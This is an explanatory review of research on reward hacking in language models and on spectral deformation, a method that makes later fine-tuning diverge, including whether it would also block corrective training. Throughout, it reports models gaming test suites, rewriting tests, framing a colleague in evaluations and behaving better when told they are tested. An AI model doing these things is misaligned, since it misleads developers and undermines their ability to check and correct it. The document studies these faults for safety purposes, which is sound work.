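# Fine-tuning obstruction that also blocks later corrective training

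## Background: correcting reward hacking and making the correction last

Fine-tuning obstruction means altering a trained language model so that later training toward some behavior is slow, fails or damages the model. Researchers developed most of the methods for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) so that anyone can train the models further. The methods are meant to prevent harmful fine-tuning, such as training a model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons. A developer who has corrected reward hacking in a model might also use them to keep it from returning. However, an alteration that keeps later training from bringing back one fault may also keep it from removing another.

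### Reward hacking and its correction

Developers teach language models many skills by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The check only approximates what the developer wants. Reward hacking is scoring well on the check in a way its designers did not intend.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and scored its programs with a test suite that had known holes. On one sorting problem, the model's program sorted the list at training step 20. By step 140, it left the list unsorted and returned an object that compares as equal to anything, so it passed every test that compared the output with the correct list. The model wrote in its reasoning that the list was unsorted. Beigi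 and colleagues counted an answer as a hack when it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the flawed suite and below 0.1 on a complete suite not used in training. Late in training, about 65% of answers were hacks.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied a cruder loophole. Models earned half a point if their code compiled and three more if it passed every test, but they could rewrite the tests. After some failed attempts and a period of solving the problems honestly, they settled on replacing the test logic with print statements, so the tests passed whatever the code did.

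Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Each training step measures a loss, the gap between the model's answers and the wanted ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Corrective training is fine-tuning meant to remove a learned fault, in this case reward hacking. The developer might replace the leaky tests with complete ones, or supply honest solutions to the prompts that used to elicit the hack. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on a mixture that included 605 demonstrations of reward hacking. Deleting 151 of them did not change the model's hacking score, but replacing the same 151 with good-faith answers to the same prompts lowered it by 21 points out of 100.

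### Why a correction may not last

Beigi and colleagues also corrected their model by switching to the complete tests at about step 180, when hacking was at 40%. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and honest solutions recovered to nearly half of all answers. After 80 steps they brought back the leaky tests, without telling the model about either change. Hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

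This return of a removed behavior or ability under further training is called relearning. Researchers usually measure it as Beigi and colleagues did, by the number of training steps needed to reach a set score. A second measurement in their study helps explain the speed of relearning. Throughout, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The share of solutions on which the model gave strong answers to all three questions stayed near 73% during the correction, so the model still knew how to cheat after it had stopped.

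*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a demanding standard for having removed an ability: restoring it should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Restoring the ability in 22 steps, compared with 164 to create it, falls well short of that. This result comes from a single coding set-up and a short correction, and a longer correction might have removed the ability more thoroughly.

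Earlier work makes the result unsurprising. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them. Later training on a related task can revive the covered ability after a few steps. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports a similar rebound, in which models quickly return to their pretraining behavior once training pushes against their alignment. This finding applies less well to a hack learned during reinforcement learning, because the hack is not pretraining behavior and models need not return to it in the same way.

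Testing the corrected model will not show whether the correction is deep or shallow. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that tests of a model's current inputs and outputs cannot distinguish models that stay aligned after an update from models that do not. A 3% hacking rate, for example, does not show whether the correction will survive an update.

The hack can return by accident. Reward flaws are easy to miss, and a developer who trains a corrected model on new coding tasks may be training it on a new leaky test suite. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a security setting, where a motivated attacker works to defeat the protection, from a safety setting, where the aim is to prevent accidents. A relapse during the developer's own training belongs to the safety setting, where obstruction is easier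 because no one is trying to get around it.

### What obstruction blocks and what it costs

Obstruction makes a behavior or ability harder for later training to bring out, but unlike removal, it may leave that behavior or ability in the model. Rosati and colleagues aim to maximize the number of training steps someone needs to reach the unwanted behavior, using a single change made in advance that doesn't affect the model's current performance.

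One way to raise that number is to increase the curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. Where the loss bends sharply, large steps overshoot, so training has to take small ones. Using a higher learning rate anyway makes training diverge, which breaks the model instead of improving it. Several papers count divergence as successful obstruction. Rosati and colleagues do so once perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, has doubled.

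Relearning speed depends so heavily on the learning rate that a relearning figure means little unless the learning rate is given with it. The same paper includes a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. It regained a score of 60% on a test of that knowledge in about 120 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and in about 20 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

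Obstruction can get in the way of three kinds of later training, and they matter to different people:

- Further alignment training is the developer's own work on how the model behaves. It includes corrective training, for instance after someone discovers a new way in which the model cheats.
- Benign fine-tuning has a harmless purpose, such as adapting the model to a company's documents. Customers and users do much of it.
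- Capability updates are the developer's additions of general skill or knowledge.

Trainability is how well an obstructed model still learns from harmless or corrective data. A method could in principle block learning from one kind of data but not the other, so a single trainability score can be misleading.

Capability loss is the reduction in general ability that the obstruction itself causes, before any later training. It affects everyone who uses the model, including people who will never train it. An obstruction can slow later training with little or no capability loss. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, moved scores on standard benchmarks by about one point at most, yet it aims to slow training on all data, including harmless data. A customer who only asks the model questions would hardly notice the obstruction, but a developer trying to correct the model would.

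### Four conditions for a good defense

Researchers usually judge defenses against harmful fine-tuning by the four conditions in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024). The conditions assume an attacker who has a safe model, a harmful dataset and a limited training budget.

| Condition | One-line test |
|---|---|
| Resistance | Train on harmful data: does the harmfulness score stay below a limit set in advance? |
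| Stability | Run standard benchmarks before and after the defense: are the scores about the same? |
| Generalization | Build the defense with some harmful examples and attack with others: does it still hold? |
| Trainability | Train on a harmless task: does the model improve as much, in about as many steps, as an undefended one? |

Strong resistance requires the harmfulness score to stay under the limit however many training steps the attacker runs. Weak resistance requires only that crossing the limit take more steps than the attacker has the resources to run. Generalization can likewise mean resistance to new examples of the same harm or to a different harm altogether. Stability requires that the defense not degrade the model's general capabilities. Trainability is optional, because a model that cannot learn anything new is still safe from the attacker. Rosati and colleagues wanted it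 anyway, because people with harmless reasons to train a model would otherwise have an incentive to remove the defense.

Their small demonstration shows that a defense can meet some of the conditions and fail others. They took the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and trained it to refuse harmful questions while raising its loss on harmful answers. They then attacked it with 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs. After 75 steps its harmfulness rating was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before the attack, and the defense had not raised the loss on ordinary text. But the model could no longer learn a harmless task, turning sentences about video games into structured records. By step 75 of the attack its answers were also just strings of stray words, which rated low on harmfulness. The defense failed at learning rates above 8 × 10⁻⁵, where the attack still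 produced harmful behavior.

None of the four conditions tests whether the developer can still correct the model. Trainability comes closest, but its definition allows any harmless dataset, and the recommended tasks, such as the video-game records, are very different from the training the defense is meant to block. Corrective data closely resemble that training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model taught to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. The cheating and corrective answers respond to the same question with the same hint, and their reasoning opens with the same words before one turns to the hint and the other to the correct answer. An obstruction that made the model hard to retrain on such questions could stall the correction without affecting the video-game task. This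 is an inference, but the standard tests would not detect the problem if it were real. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for defenses of this kind, also scores harmfulness after an attack and usefulness on benign tasks.

The gap exists because the conditions describe an open-weight model after release, when the developer no longer trains it and whoever trains it next is a stranger. The conditions also assume that the model is already safe when the defense is applied, which is a large assumption for reward hacking. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes in their leaky tests, the hacking moved to the third, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. A correction aimed at the loopholes a developer knows about may leave others usable, and obstruction applied at that point could preserve them.

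### The evidence available

A direct test would teach a model to reward hack, correct it, obstruct relearning, confirm that a flawed reward no longer easily brings the hacking back, and then try to correct the model again. Eight literature searches in October 2026 found no published study that obstructs relearning in a reward-hacking model and then attempts a second correction, though they may have missed some, particularly recent ones.

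Nearly all measurements of obstruction come from models protected against harmful fine-tuning. The protection is meant to stop them from answering dangerous questions or recalling hazardous knowledge. The attacks mostly use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, while reward hacking usually arises in reinforcement learning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* explicitly excludes reinforcement learning from its framework. Conclusions about reward hacking must therefore be inferred from these models, and the inference is weaker when a method relies on details of supervised training.

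He et al. come closest to running the missing experiment. Their cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed the planted hint on 70% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Ordinary supervised correction reduced this to 5.9%, and their own method, which also trains the model to recover from half-finished cheating answers, reduced it to 2.0%. When they trained the corrected models on 2,000 fresh examples of cheating, the rates rose to 35.5% for ordinary correction and 21.8% for their method. After 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning, the rates were 11.1% and 4.1%, so even harmless training weakened the correction somewhat.

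This is closer to durable correction than to obstruction, since He and colleagues did nothing to slow training as such. Following a hint in an exam question is also a simpler behavior than gaming a test suite, though the two are related. The advantage did not hold on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where ordinary supervised correction held up better against the 2,000 cheating examples. The main text reports no second correction, so it is unknown whether the version that was harder to corrupt would also have been harder to fix.

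## Repairing a model that has learned to reward hack

Being able to train a model again matters mainly when the first correction did not remove all of the reward hacking. Researchers have mostly studied one correction at a time in the laboratory, so there is no good estimate of how often a developer will need a second. Their results do show how much hacking a correction tends to leave and whether anything else gets worse in the process.

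### Faults that come with the hack

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues, who named it in 2025, trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to advocate harm to humans. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that reward hacking could have the same effect. Outsiders could not tell how general this was because they had no access to Claude's weights or training details. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

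Both experiments had two versions. In the prompted version, the instructions for each coding task described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the document version, the model first trained on invented news articles, research papers and blog posts describing the hacks (about 70,000 of them in the reproduction), and the task instructions did not mention hacking. In both versions, reinforcement learning used programming problems with three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit early with a success code, or rewrite the file that configures the tests.

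Hacking was easy to reproduce. In the prompted version, all four models (two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS) learned to hack at most settings. In the document version, only the Olmo models did. Misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the share of misaligned answers over several tests, and for the Olmo models in the document version this average ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the rise came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague. One run of the 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague 65% of the time, and another run 39%. Some of the misalignment may be unrelated to hacking, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned.

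MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that training on documents about reward hacks did not by itself raise misalignment. In the reproduction by Golechha and colleagues, it did so in the two larger models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, before any reinforcement learning. If that result holds up, corrective training on honest solutions would address only part of the cause in such models, because some of the misalignment came from the documents rather than from hacking during reinforcement learning. This is an inference, as they did not try to repair their models.

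Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts, such as permission to hack, and leaves the hacking answers unchanged. The hope is that a trait requested during training will show up less when later prompts don't request it. The original experiment found a clearer effect than the reproduction, in which a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack under all six prompts. On two of the tests, the highest misalignment came from runs with inoculation prompts. With one run per prompt, this is weak evidence either way.

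Researchers found that telling a reward-hacking Olmo 32B model it was being evaluated reduced its misalignment more than telling it to behave well. They tested only two models and had little confidence in the effect. If it is real, a model could look repaired to a developer because it recognized the test.

### How much hacking is left

*Correct, Don't Delete* provides data to roughly estimate how much hacking remains when a developer corrects the training data. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was trained on the 605 hacking demonstrations mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. A judge model then scored its answers to 150 unseen tasks that invited cheating, on a scale from 0 (no hacking) to 100.

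| Training data | Hacking score | Answers scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.9 | 12% |
| All 605 demonstrations | 63.5 | 71% |
| 151 demonstrations deleted | 63.3 | 71% |
| 151 replaced with good-faith answers to the same prompts | about 42 | 39% |
| 151 deleted, good-faith answers to other prompts added | about 41 | 36% |

The demonstrations raised the hacking score by 42.6 points. Replacing a quarter of them left the score about 21 points above the original model's, roughly half the increase.

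That isn't surprising, because the other 454 hacking demonstrations stayed in the mixture. A developer who found and replaced all of them might do much better, although the experiment did not test this. The estimate is also imprecise, since it rests on three training runs and the interval around the 21-point improvement runs from 8 to 34 points. The experiment's plan counted the improvement as a success only if it closed at least half the gap, and the result fell 0.34 points short.

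Good-faith answers to other prompts worked about as well as answers to the original prompts. This would help a developer who can't trace every bad example, but the tasks came from only 34 templates, and many prompts were near copies.

All of these changes happened before training, so the result concerns cleaning a dataset. The paper's repair experiment was separate and used a model that had already learned to give bad medical advice. That model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of a set of open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. After 107 more training steps on 1,712 correct medical answers, the rate fell to 2.4%. The same number of steps on ordinary chat data lowered it to 14.9%. Correct answers to medical questions the model had not seen in its bad training worked as well as corrections of the bad answers.

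The repair was also incomplete, as the judge rated the repaired models' medical answers 10 to 13 points below the original model's 85.5. Multiple-choice medical benchmarks would not have revealed the damage. The badly trained models' pooled benchmark scores stayed within a point of the original's, even though a judge rated their written answers more than 50 points lower. A developer who relied on such benchmarks could stop correcting too early.

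It is also unclear whether the repair lasts. *Correct, Don't Delete* did not train the repaired models further, and earlier work it cites gives some reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues needed no more than 35 steps to repair a model trained on insecure code, but suggested that repair with data from another subject mainly suppresses the fault. Dubiński and colleagues found that after harmless training, a model can appear aligned on the standard questions but still show misalignment when prompts resemble the bad training.

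Nobody in that study repaired a reward-hacking model this way. The nearest evidence is still the correction by He and colleagues, which removed most of a simple cheat, at least on the questions used to measure it.

### Correcting the reward

A developer can also fix the reward and train again. This is harder when answers can't be checked automatically, as in counseling or fiction. In those areas, the score often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred.

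Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counseling patients, using a reward model built from the preferences of clinical psychologists. They counted it as reward hacking when the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark of mental health conversations fell. In training, the reward model's score kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 by the end of the 200 steps. The share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A model trained to write stories similarly ended up putting the word "galactic" in almost all of them.

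The researchers then tried to close the gaps in the counseling reward model. They used their list of exploited habits, and the answers that showed them, to build about 15,000 new pairs. Each pair contained two answers to the same prompt, one with none of the habits and one with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs, retrained the reward model and trained a counseling model against it. The benchmark score rose and then fell again while the new reward model's score kept rising, and the exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones.

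The retrained reward model agreed with human preferences on 78.61% of held-out pairs and the old one on 78.48%, so a developer could not have used this standard measure to tell whether the correction had worked. The new data may also have limited the correction. The preferred answer in each pair had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new pairs could have passed on any other biases that model had.

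These habits are mild compared with rigging a test suite, and Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model, not the model that had learned to exploit it. Still, the pattern resembles what Beigi and colleagues saw when they closed only some of their loopholes. A developer would learn about the new exploits only after the first correction.

Continued correction did work. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of recent answers, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and wrote penalties for them. A smaller model then applied the penalties to every answer. The counseling run accumulated 20 penalties over its 200 steps and averaged 3.84 on the benchmark late in training, compared with 3.39 without them. The rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of the penalty, while the most common persisted at low rates until the end. Because penalties are written only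 for habits that already appear in the answers, the model must keep learning from corrections after the first one. An obstruction that slowed all learning partway through the run would have slowed the later corrections too.

### A repair that can strengthen another fault

Consistency training pushes a model to give similar answers to related inputs, or across several attempts at the same input. It is attractive because it needs few human labels. In the most common form, the model answers a set of prompts, a rule selects some of the answers, and the model trains on those.

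Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults each and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Reward hacking fell in 63% of the runs on hacking models. The most effective method trains a model's internal activations on a prompt containing a biasing cue to match its activations without the cue. It lowered the hacking rate in all 20 runs, by 55 points on average. The outcome reversed for sycophantic models, which confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, and the activation-matching method made it worse in most runs, by 19 points on average.

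Each model had only one of the faults, so no single model swapped hacking for sycophancy in this experiment. The risk is to a developer whose model has both faults, or has a mild form of one that nobody has noticed. Compliance with harmful requests also rose after consistency training. The models scored almost zero on a separate test of it before the training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs, to an average of 0.113.

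Sycophancy increased mainly in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 versions, it rose by about 20 points in the base models and did not change in the instruction-tuned ones. Most deployed models are instruction-tuned, so the danger may be smaller for them.

Africa and Mani propose that the effect depends on how varied the behavior is. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed template of validation and praise, while hacking answers range from guessing test cases to repeating a question to raise a count. When they compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts, the difference was about ten times greater for hacking. On their explanation, training a model on its own typical answers strengthens a behavior that takes a consistent form and weakens one that takes many forms. Their control experiment supports part of this. Training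 the models on one of their own answers per prompt, without selecting among answers, lowered hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy roughly unchanged, so the selection seems to be what made sycophancy worse.

If that is right, consistency training may work less well on the hacks that matter most, those learned by reinforcement learning. The hacking models in the study learned from examples of five different strategies. Models that learn to hack by reinforcement learning often settle on one, as the models that replaced their tests with print statements did, and this makes their hacking more uniform, closer to sycophancy. In exploratory runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training increased reward hacking, but there was only one run per setting, and the researchers suggest greater coherence in larger models as one of several possible reasons.

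Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with faults like sycophancy before consistency training and to test for new problems afterward. Those tests may well find a problem, and correcting it requires a model that can still learn from corrective training.

### Why a developer might obstruct anyway

All of this favors keeping a model easy to train. The argument for obstruction is that a corrected model usually goes back into training, which is how it learned the hack.

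A model can return to reward hacking soon after stopping. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters stopped rewriting their tests after about ten steps, because their own programs failed the new tests, and started again at about step 25. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model hacked on 99.9% of the test problems where it could, and the smaller one on 78.9%. The same sequence appeared in all five repetitions.

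Hacking returned when the model earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model earned enough reward honestly and never returned to hacking, while the weaker model still did. The researchers also limited how many correct answers could count toward each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower.

Nobody had corrected these models, which stopped hacking only because it brought no extra reward, so using the result to argue for obstruction is an inference. But if a loophole remains, a developer who corrects a model and then trains it on harder problems recreates the condition that brought the hacking back. Closing the loopholes the developer knows about would remove the incentive to exploit them. Obstruction would leave the incentive in place but slow the model's return to hacking, and it would have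 to keep working for as long as honest solutions stayed scarce.

To reduce hacking, the researchers lowered the reward for answers whose internal activations pointed toward taking a shortcut. This penalty, applied throughout training, cut hacking to 24.9% in the larger model and 15.1% in the smaller one but did not eliminate it. The direction they used to detect shortcuts barely changed during reinforcement learning, whether or not the model could hack. The models seem to have had a concept of shortcuts before they learned to take them, and corrective training that changes only their behavior would leave that concept available.

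*Language Models Resist Alignment* offered a more general reason in 2024 to expect corrections to wear off. It treats a language model as a compressor of its training data. The better the model predicts a dataset, the less space the dataset takes to store, and because the model's capacity is limited, it fits the largest datasets best. Suppose a model is pretrained on data D₁, aligned on a much smaller dataset D₂, and then trained on a still smaller amount of new data. The paper's theorem states that the fit to D₂ worsens faster than the fit to D₁ by a factor on the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant. The paper calls this elasticity and compares it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

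The theorem generously assumes that the model fits all the data jointly, although real fine-tuning is sequential. It also assumes a particular distribution for each dataset, which the paper lists as its main theoretical limitation. The experiments are more persuasive. Researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversation, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples scored better at first but worse after the opposite training. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models pretrained on more text. This evidence suggests that more corrective data of the same kind does not make a correction last, which is a reason to look for another way to protect it.

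Elasticity alone should wear away a hack learned in reinforcement learning as well as the correction, since neither is pretraining behavior. Measurements of hacking itself came only later. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, hacking returned quickly while the leaky tests were again rewarding it, so the reward probably contributed more to its return than any pull toward pretraining behavior.

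The theory would apply more directly if the pretraining text described the hack. Golechha and colleagues think that documents about reward hacking could easily slip into pretraining data and may already have done so. Their models trained on invented documents named the specific hacks in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for models without that training. Unless encouraged to hack, the models trained on the documents still did so very rarely until reinforcement learning rewarded it. Corrective training on honest solutions probably would not remove that knowledge, so an obstruction meant to keep the hack from returning would have to slow the reinforcement learning that trains the model to use it.

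## Spectral deformation: an obstruction that stops all further training

To keep a corrected model from hacking again, a developer needs a way to slow the training that would teach it to hack. Spectral deformation (SpecDef) slows all training, which would include corrective training. Rosati and colleagues apply it once, by altering a few of the model's weight matrices. The model's answers stay almost exactly the same, but ordinary training steps now have such large effects that they break the model.

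### Why curvature limits the training step

The loss ½Lw², where w is a single weight, has its minimum at w = 0 and curvature L. Its slope at w is Lw, and a training step with learning rate η subtracts η times the slope from the weight. The new weight is (1 − ηL)w, so every step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηL.

If ηL equals 1, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. If ηL is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots the minimum but gets closer to it with each step. If ηL is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, and training diverges. The table shows the steps for a learning rate of 0.1, starting from w = 1.

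| Curvature L | Each step multiplies the error by | Steps until the error is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 44 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 7 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 44 |
| 25 | −1.5 | never (the error is about 58 times its starting size after ten steps) |

At a fixed learning rate, then, raising the curvature speeds training up before it breaks it. Both effects appear in the experiments with SpecDef.

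With only one weight, a lower learning rate would fully make up for higher curvature, because the slope is steeper in proportion. Real models have billions of weights and usually use one learning rate for most of them. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 10,000 and another a curvature of 1. The learning rate has to stay below 0.0002, or the first weight diverges. At 0.0001, the second weight needs about 46,000 steps to cover 99% of the distance to its minimum. If both curvatures were 1, a learning rate of 1 would bring both weights to the minimum in a single step. The slowdown comes from the ratio between the two curvatures, called the condition number.

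For a whole model, L is the smoothness constant, a limit on how fast the slope can change as the weights move. L is at least as large as the sharpest curvature in any direction. Rosati and colleagues rely on two standard results that relate L to the number of training steps, k. In both, d is the distance from the starting weights to a point where training can stop.

- For plain gradient descent, the method in the example above, bringing the slope down to a size ε takes k ≥ (Ld)²/ε² steps.
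- For Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum, bringing the loss within ε of its minimum takes k ≥ √(2Ld²/ε) − 1 steps. This result assumes a bowl-shaped loss.

Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the gradient-descent figure by 100 million and Nesterov's by about 100. But both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, and a particular fine-tuning run may need fewer. The loss of a language model also does not have a simple bowl shape. The theory explains why SpecDef should work, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

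Another option from the formulas is to increase d by moving the model far from any weights that would produce the unwanted behavior. Rosati and colleagues reject this because a pretrained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push it away did not work. Trapping the model in a bad local minimum, a dip in the loss that training cannot climb out of, is no more promising because such dips are rare in large networks and hard to find, which leaves curvature as the remaining option.

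### How SpecDef raises curvature without changing the answers

A language model processes its inputs largely by multiplying them by a series of weight matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that the loss's sharpest curvature is at least as large as a product of several factors, one of which is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. The other factors depend on the surrounding parts of the network and how well their directions align with that matrix. Poor alignment weakens the guarantee, so the developer may have to alter more layers. In a tiny three-layer network, raising the singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the measured curvature from about 1.5 to 580.

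Raising a singular value on its own would ruin the model's answers, so SpecDef adds a layer that cancels the change:

1. Choose a weight matrix and split it into its singular values and the directions they stretch.
2. Multiply the largest few singular values by a number α, the multiplier, and reassemble the matrix.
3. Insert a new layer directly after it that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

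The two matrices multiplied together equal the original, so the outputs change only by rounding errors.

A layer with a single weight shows why training then becomes difficult. Suppose the weight is 2, so an input of 3 gives 6. With a multiplier of 10,000, the weight becomes 20,000 and the new layer's weight is 0.0001, so an input of 3 still gives 6. If a training step then adds 0.0001 to the new weight, the output jumps from 6 to 12. Adding 0.0001 to the original weight of 2 would have given 6.0003. The same step has 20,000 times the effect, whether the training data teach the model to cheat or to stop cheating.

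The alteration needs no training and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B. In the main language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers.

### Tests on language models

The main test started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with ELM, an unlearning method, to forget hazardous biology. The researchers tried to reteach the subject with 1,020 multiple-choice questions and tested the model on 255 others. They stopped each run when the score passed 60%, when perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled, or after 510 steps.

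At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the model otherwise relearned the subject in about 120 steps, all three runs with a multiplier of 10,000 diverged, after 13 steps on average. The score was still 20.4%, as it was before relearning, so the model diverged before it recovered any biology. At every higher learning rate tested, it diverged by step 10.

A multiplier of 1,000 was less reliable. At the lowest learning rate, the runs lasted 176 steps on average with a standard deviation of 288, consistent with two runs of 10 steps and one of the full 510.

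Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop. The researchers trained Llama on questions paired with harmful answers and ended a run when a classifier judged more than 60% of its answers harmful. The unaltered model reached that limit after 293 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With a multiplier of 10,000, the runs ended after 13 steps on average, but not all of them diverged, so at least one model crossed the harmfulness limit within about 20 steps, more than ten times as fast as the unaltered model. The multiplier had to reach one million before every run diverged at every learning rate.

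The same thing happened on a larger model. Rosati and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on harmful answers with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the unaltered model needed 580 steps to pass the limit. With a multiplier of 1,000, the average fell to 16 steps, which they count as a failure of the defense. This speed may be partly an artifact, because at least one run diverged and the classifier sometimes mistakes broken text for harmful text. With a multiplier of 10,000, all runs diverged by step 10.

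Weak multipliers speed up training because, as the one-weight table shows, they raise the curvature without making the steps diverge, so each step makes more progress. Rosati and colleagues say they intend the method only for high multipliers. Setting the multiplier too low can also undo another protection. RepNoise, an earlier defense from some of the same researchers, kept harmful answers below 10% for 2,597 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When they added SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000, the model gave harmful answers about 70% of the time after about 40 steps, and no run diverged.

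These tests do not give a multiplier that a developer could reuse when applying SpecDef against reward hacking. The biology runs and the harmful-answer runs needed different multipliers on closely related models. Altering more layers helps, but each added layer makes the model larger. Rosati and colleagues suggest starting from one divided by the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns, which is about one million for many language models, and then testing. For reward hacking, that would mean repeatedly trying to make the corrected model hack again at every plausible learning rate. If the multiplier were too low, the hack could return faster than if the developer had done nothing.

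Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, did not prevent training from failing when the multiplier was large enough. Most of the tests used AdamW, a standard choice. In the biology test, the researchers also tried three optimizers that take curvature into account. Sophia's runs all diverged at a multiplier of 1,000 and AdaHessian's at 10,000. Muon tolerated the largest multipliers, but its runs also diverged at 100,000. Switching to one of these optimizers would probably not let a developer correct a deformed model.

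### The cost to people who only use the model

As expected from the construction, benchmark scores hardly changed. Even at a multiplier of one billion, the largest changes were a one-point rise on ARC and a one-point fall on WinoGrande, both reasoning benchmarks. Changes this small and in both directions look like measurement noise.

However, the model gets bigger, because each altered layer adds an extra one that takes up memory and has to run every time someone uses the model. When Rosati and colleagues altered every layer they could in SmolLM2, it grew from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Altering five layers of a large model takes much less extra memory and computation, so they recommend changing only a few.

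Benchmarks would also miss a practical problem. People who run open-weight models often quantize them, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. When the researchers tried quantization as a way around SpecDef, it immediately destroyed the model, because low precision cannot hold numbers that are so far apart in size. They treat this as a point in the method's favor. But the protected model would also not run properly for an ordinary user with a small graphics card who never meant to train it.

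### How other methods compare

Rosati and colleagues ran the biology test on publicly released models that other researchers had protected in different ways. Most of these methods train the model to forget the subject. GradDiff, for instance, raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on ordinary text. The table lists how many steps each model took to pass 60%, or its final score if it did not pass 60% within 510 steps.

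| Model | Score before relearning | Steps at 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unprotected | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 |
| RR | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | not reached (56%) | 40 | 30 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 |
| SimNPO | 34% | not reached (50%) | 63 | 40 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached (51%) | 66 | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | not reached (46%) | 73 | 43 |
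| GradDiff | 23% | not reached (44%) | 223 | 70 |
| ELM with SpecDef, multiplier 10,000 | 20% | diverged at 13 | diverged at 10 | diverged at 10 |

At the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁶, six of the eight earlier methods looked effective. At ten times that rate, all eight models passed 60% within 70 steps.

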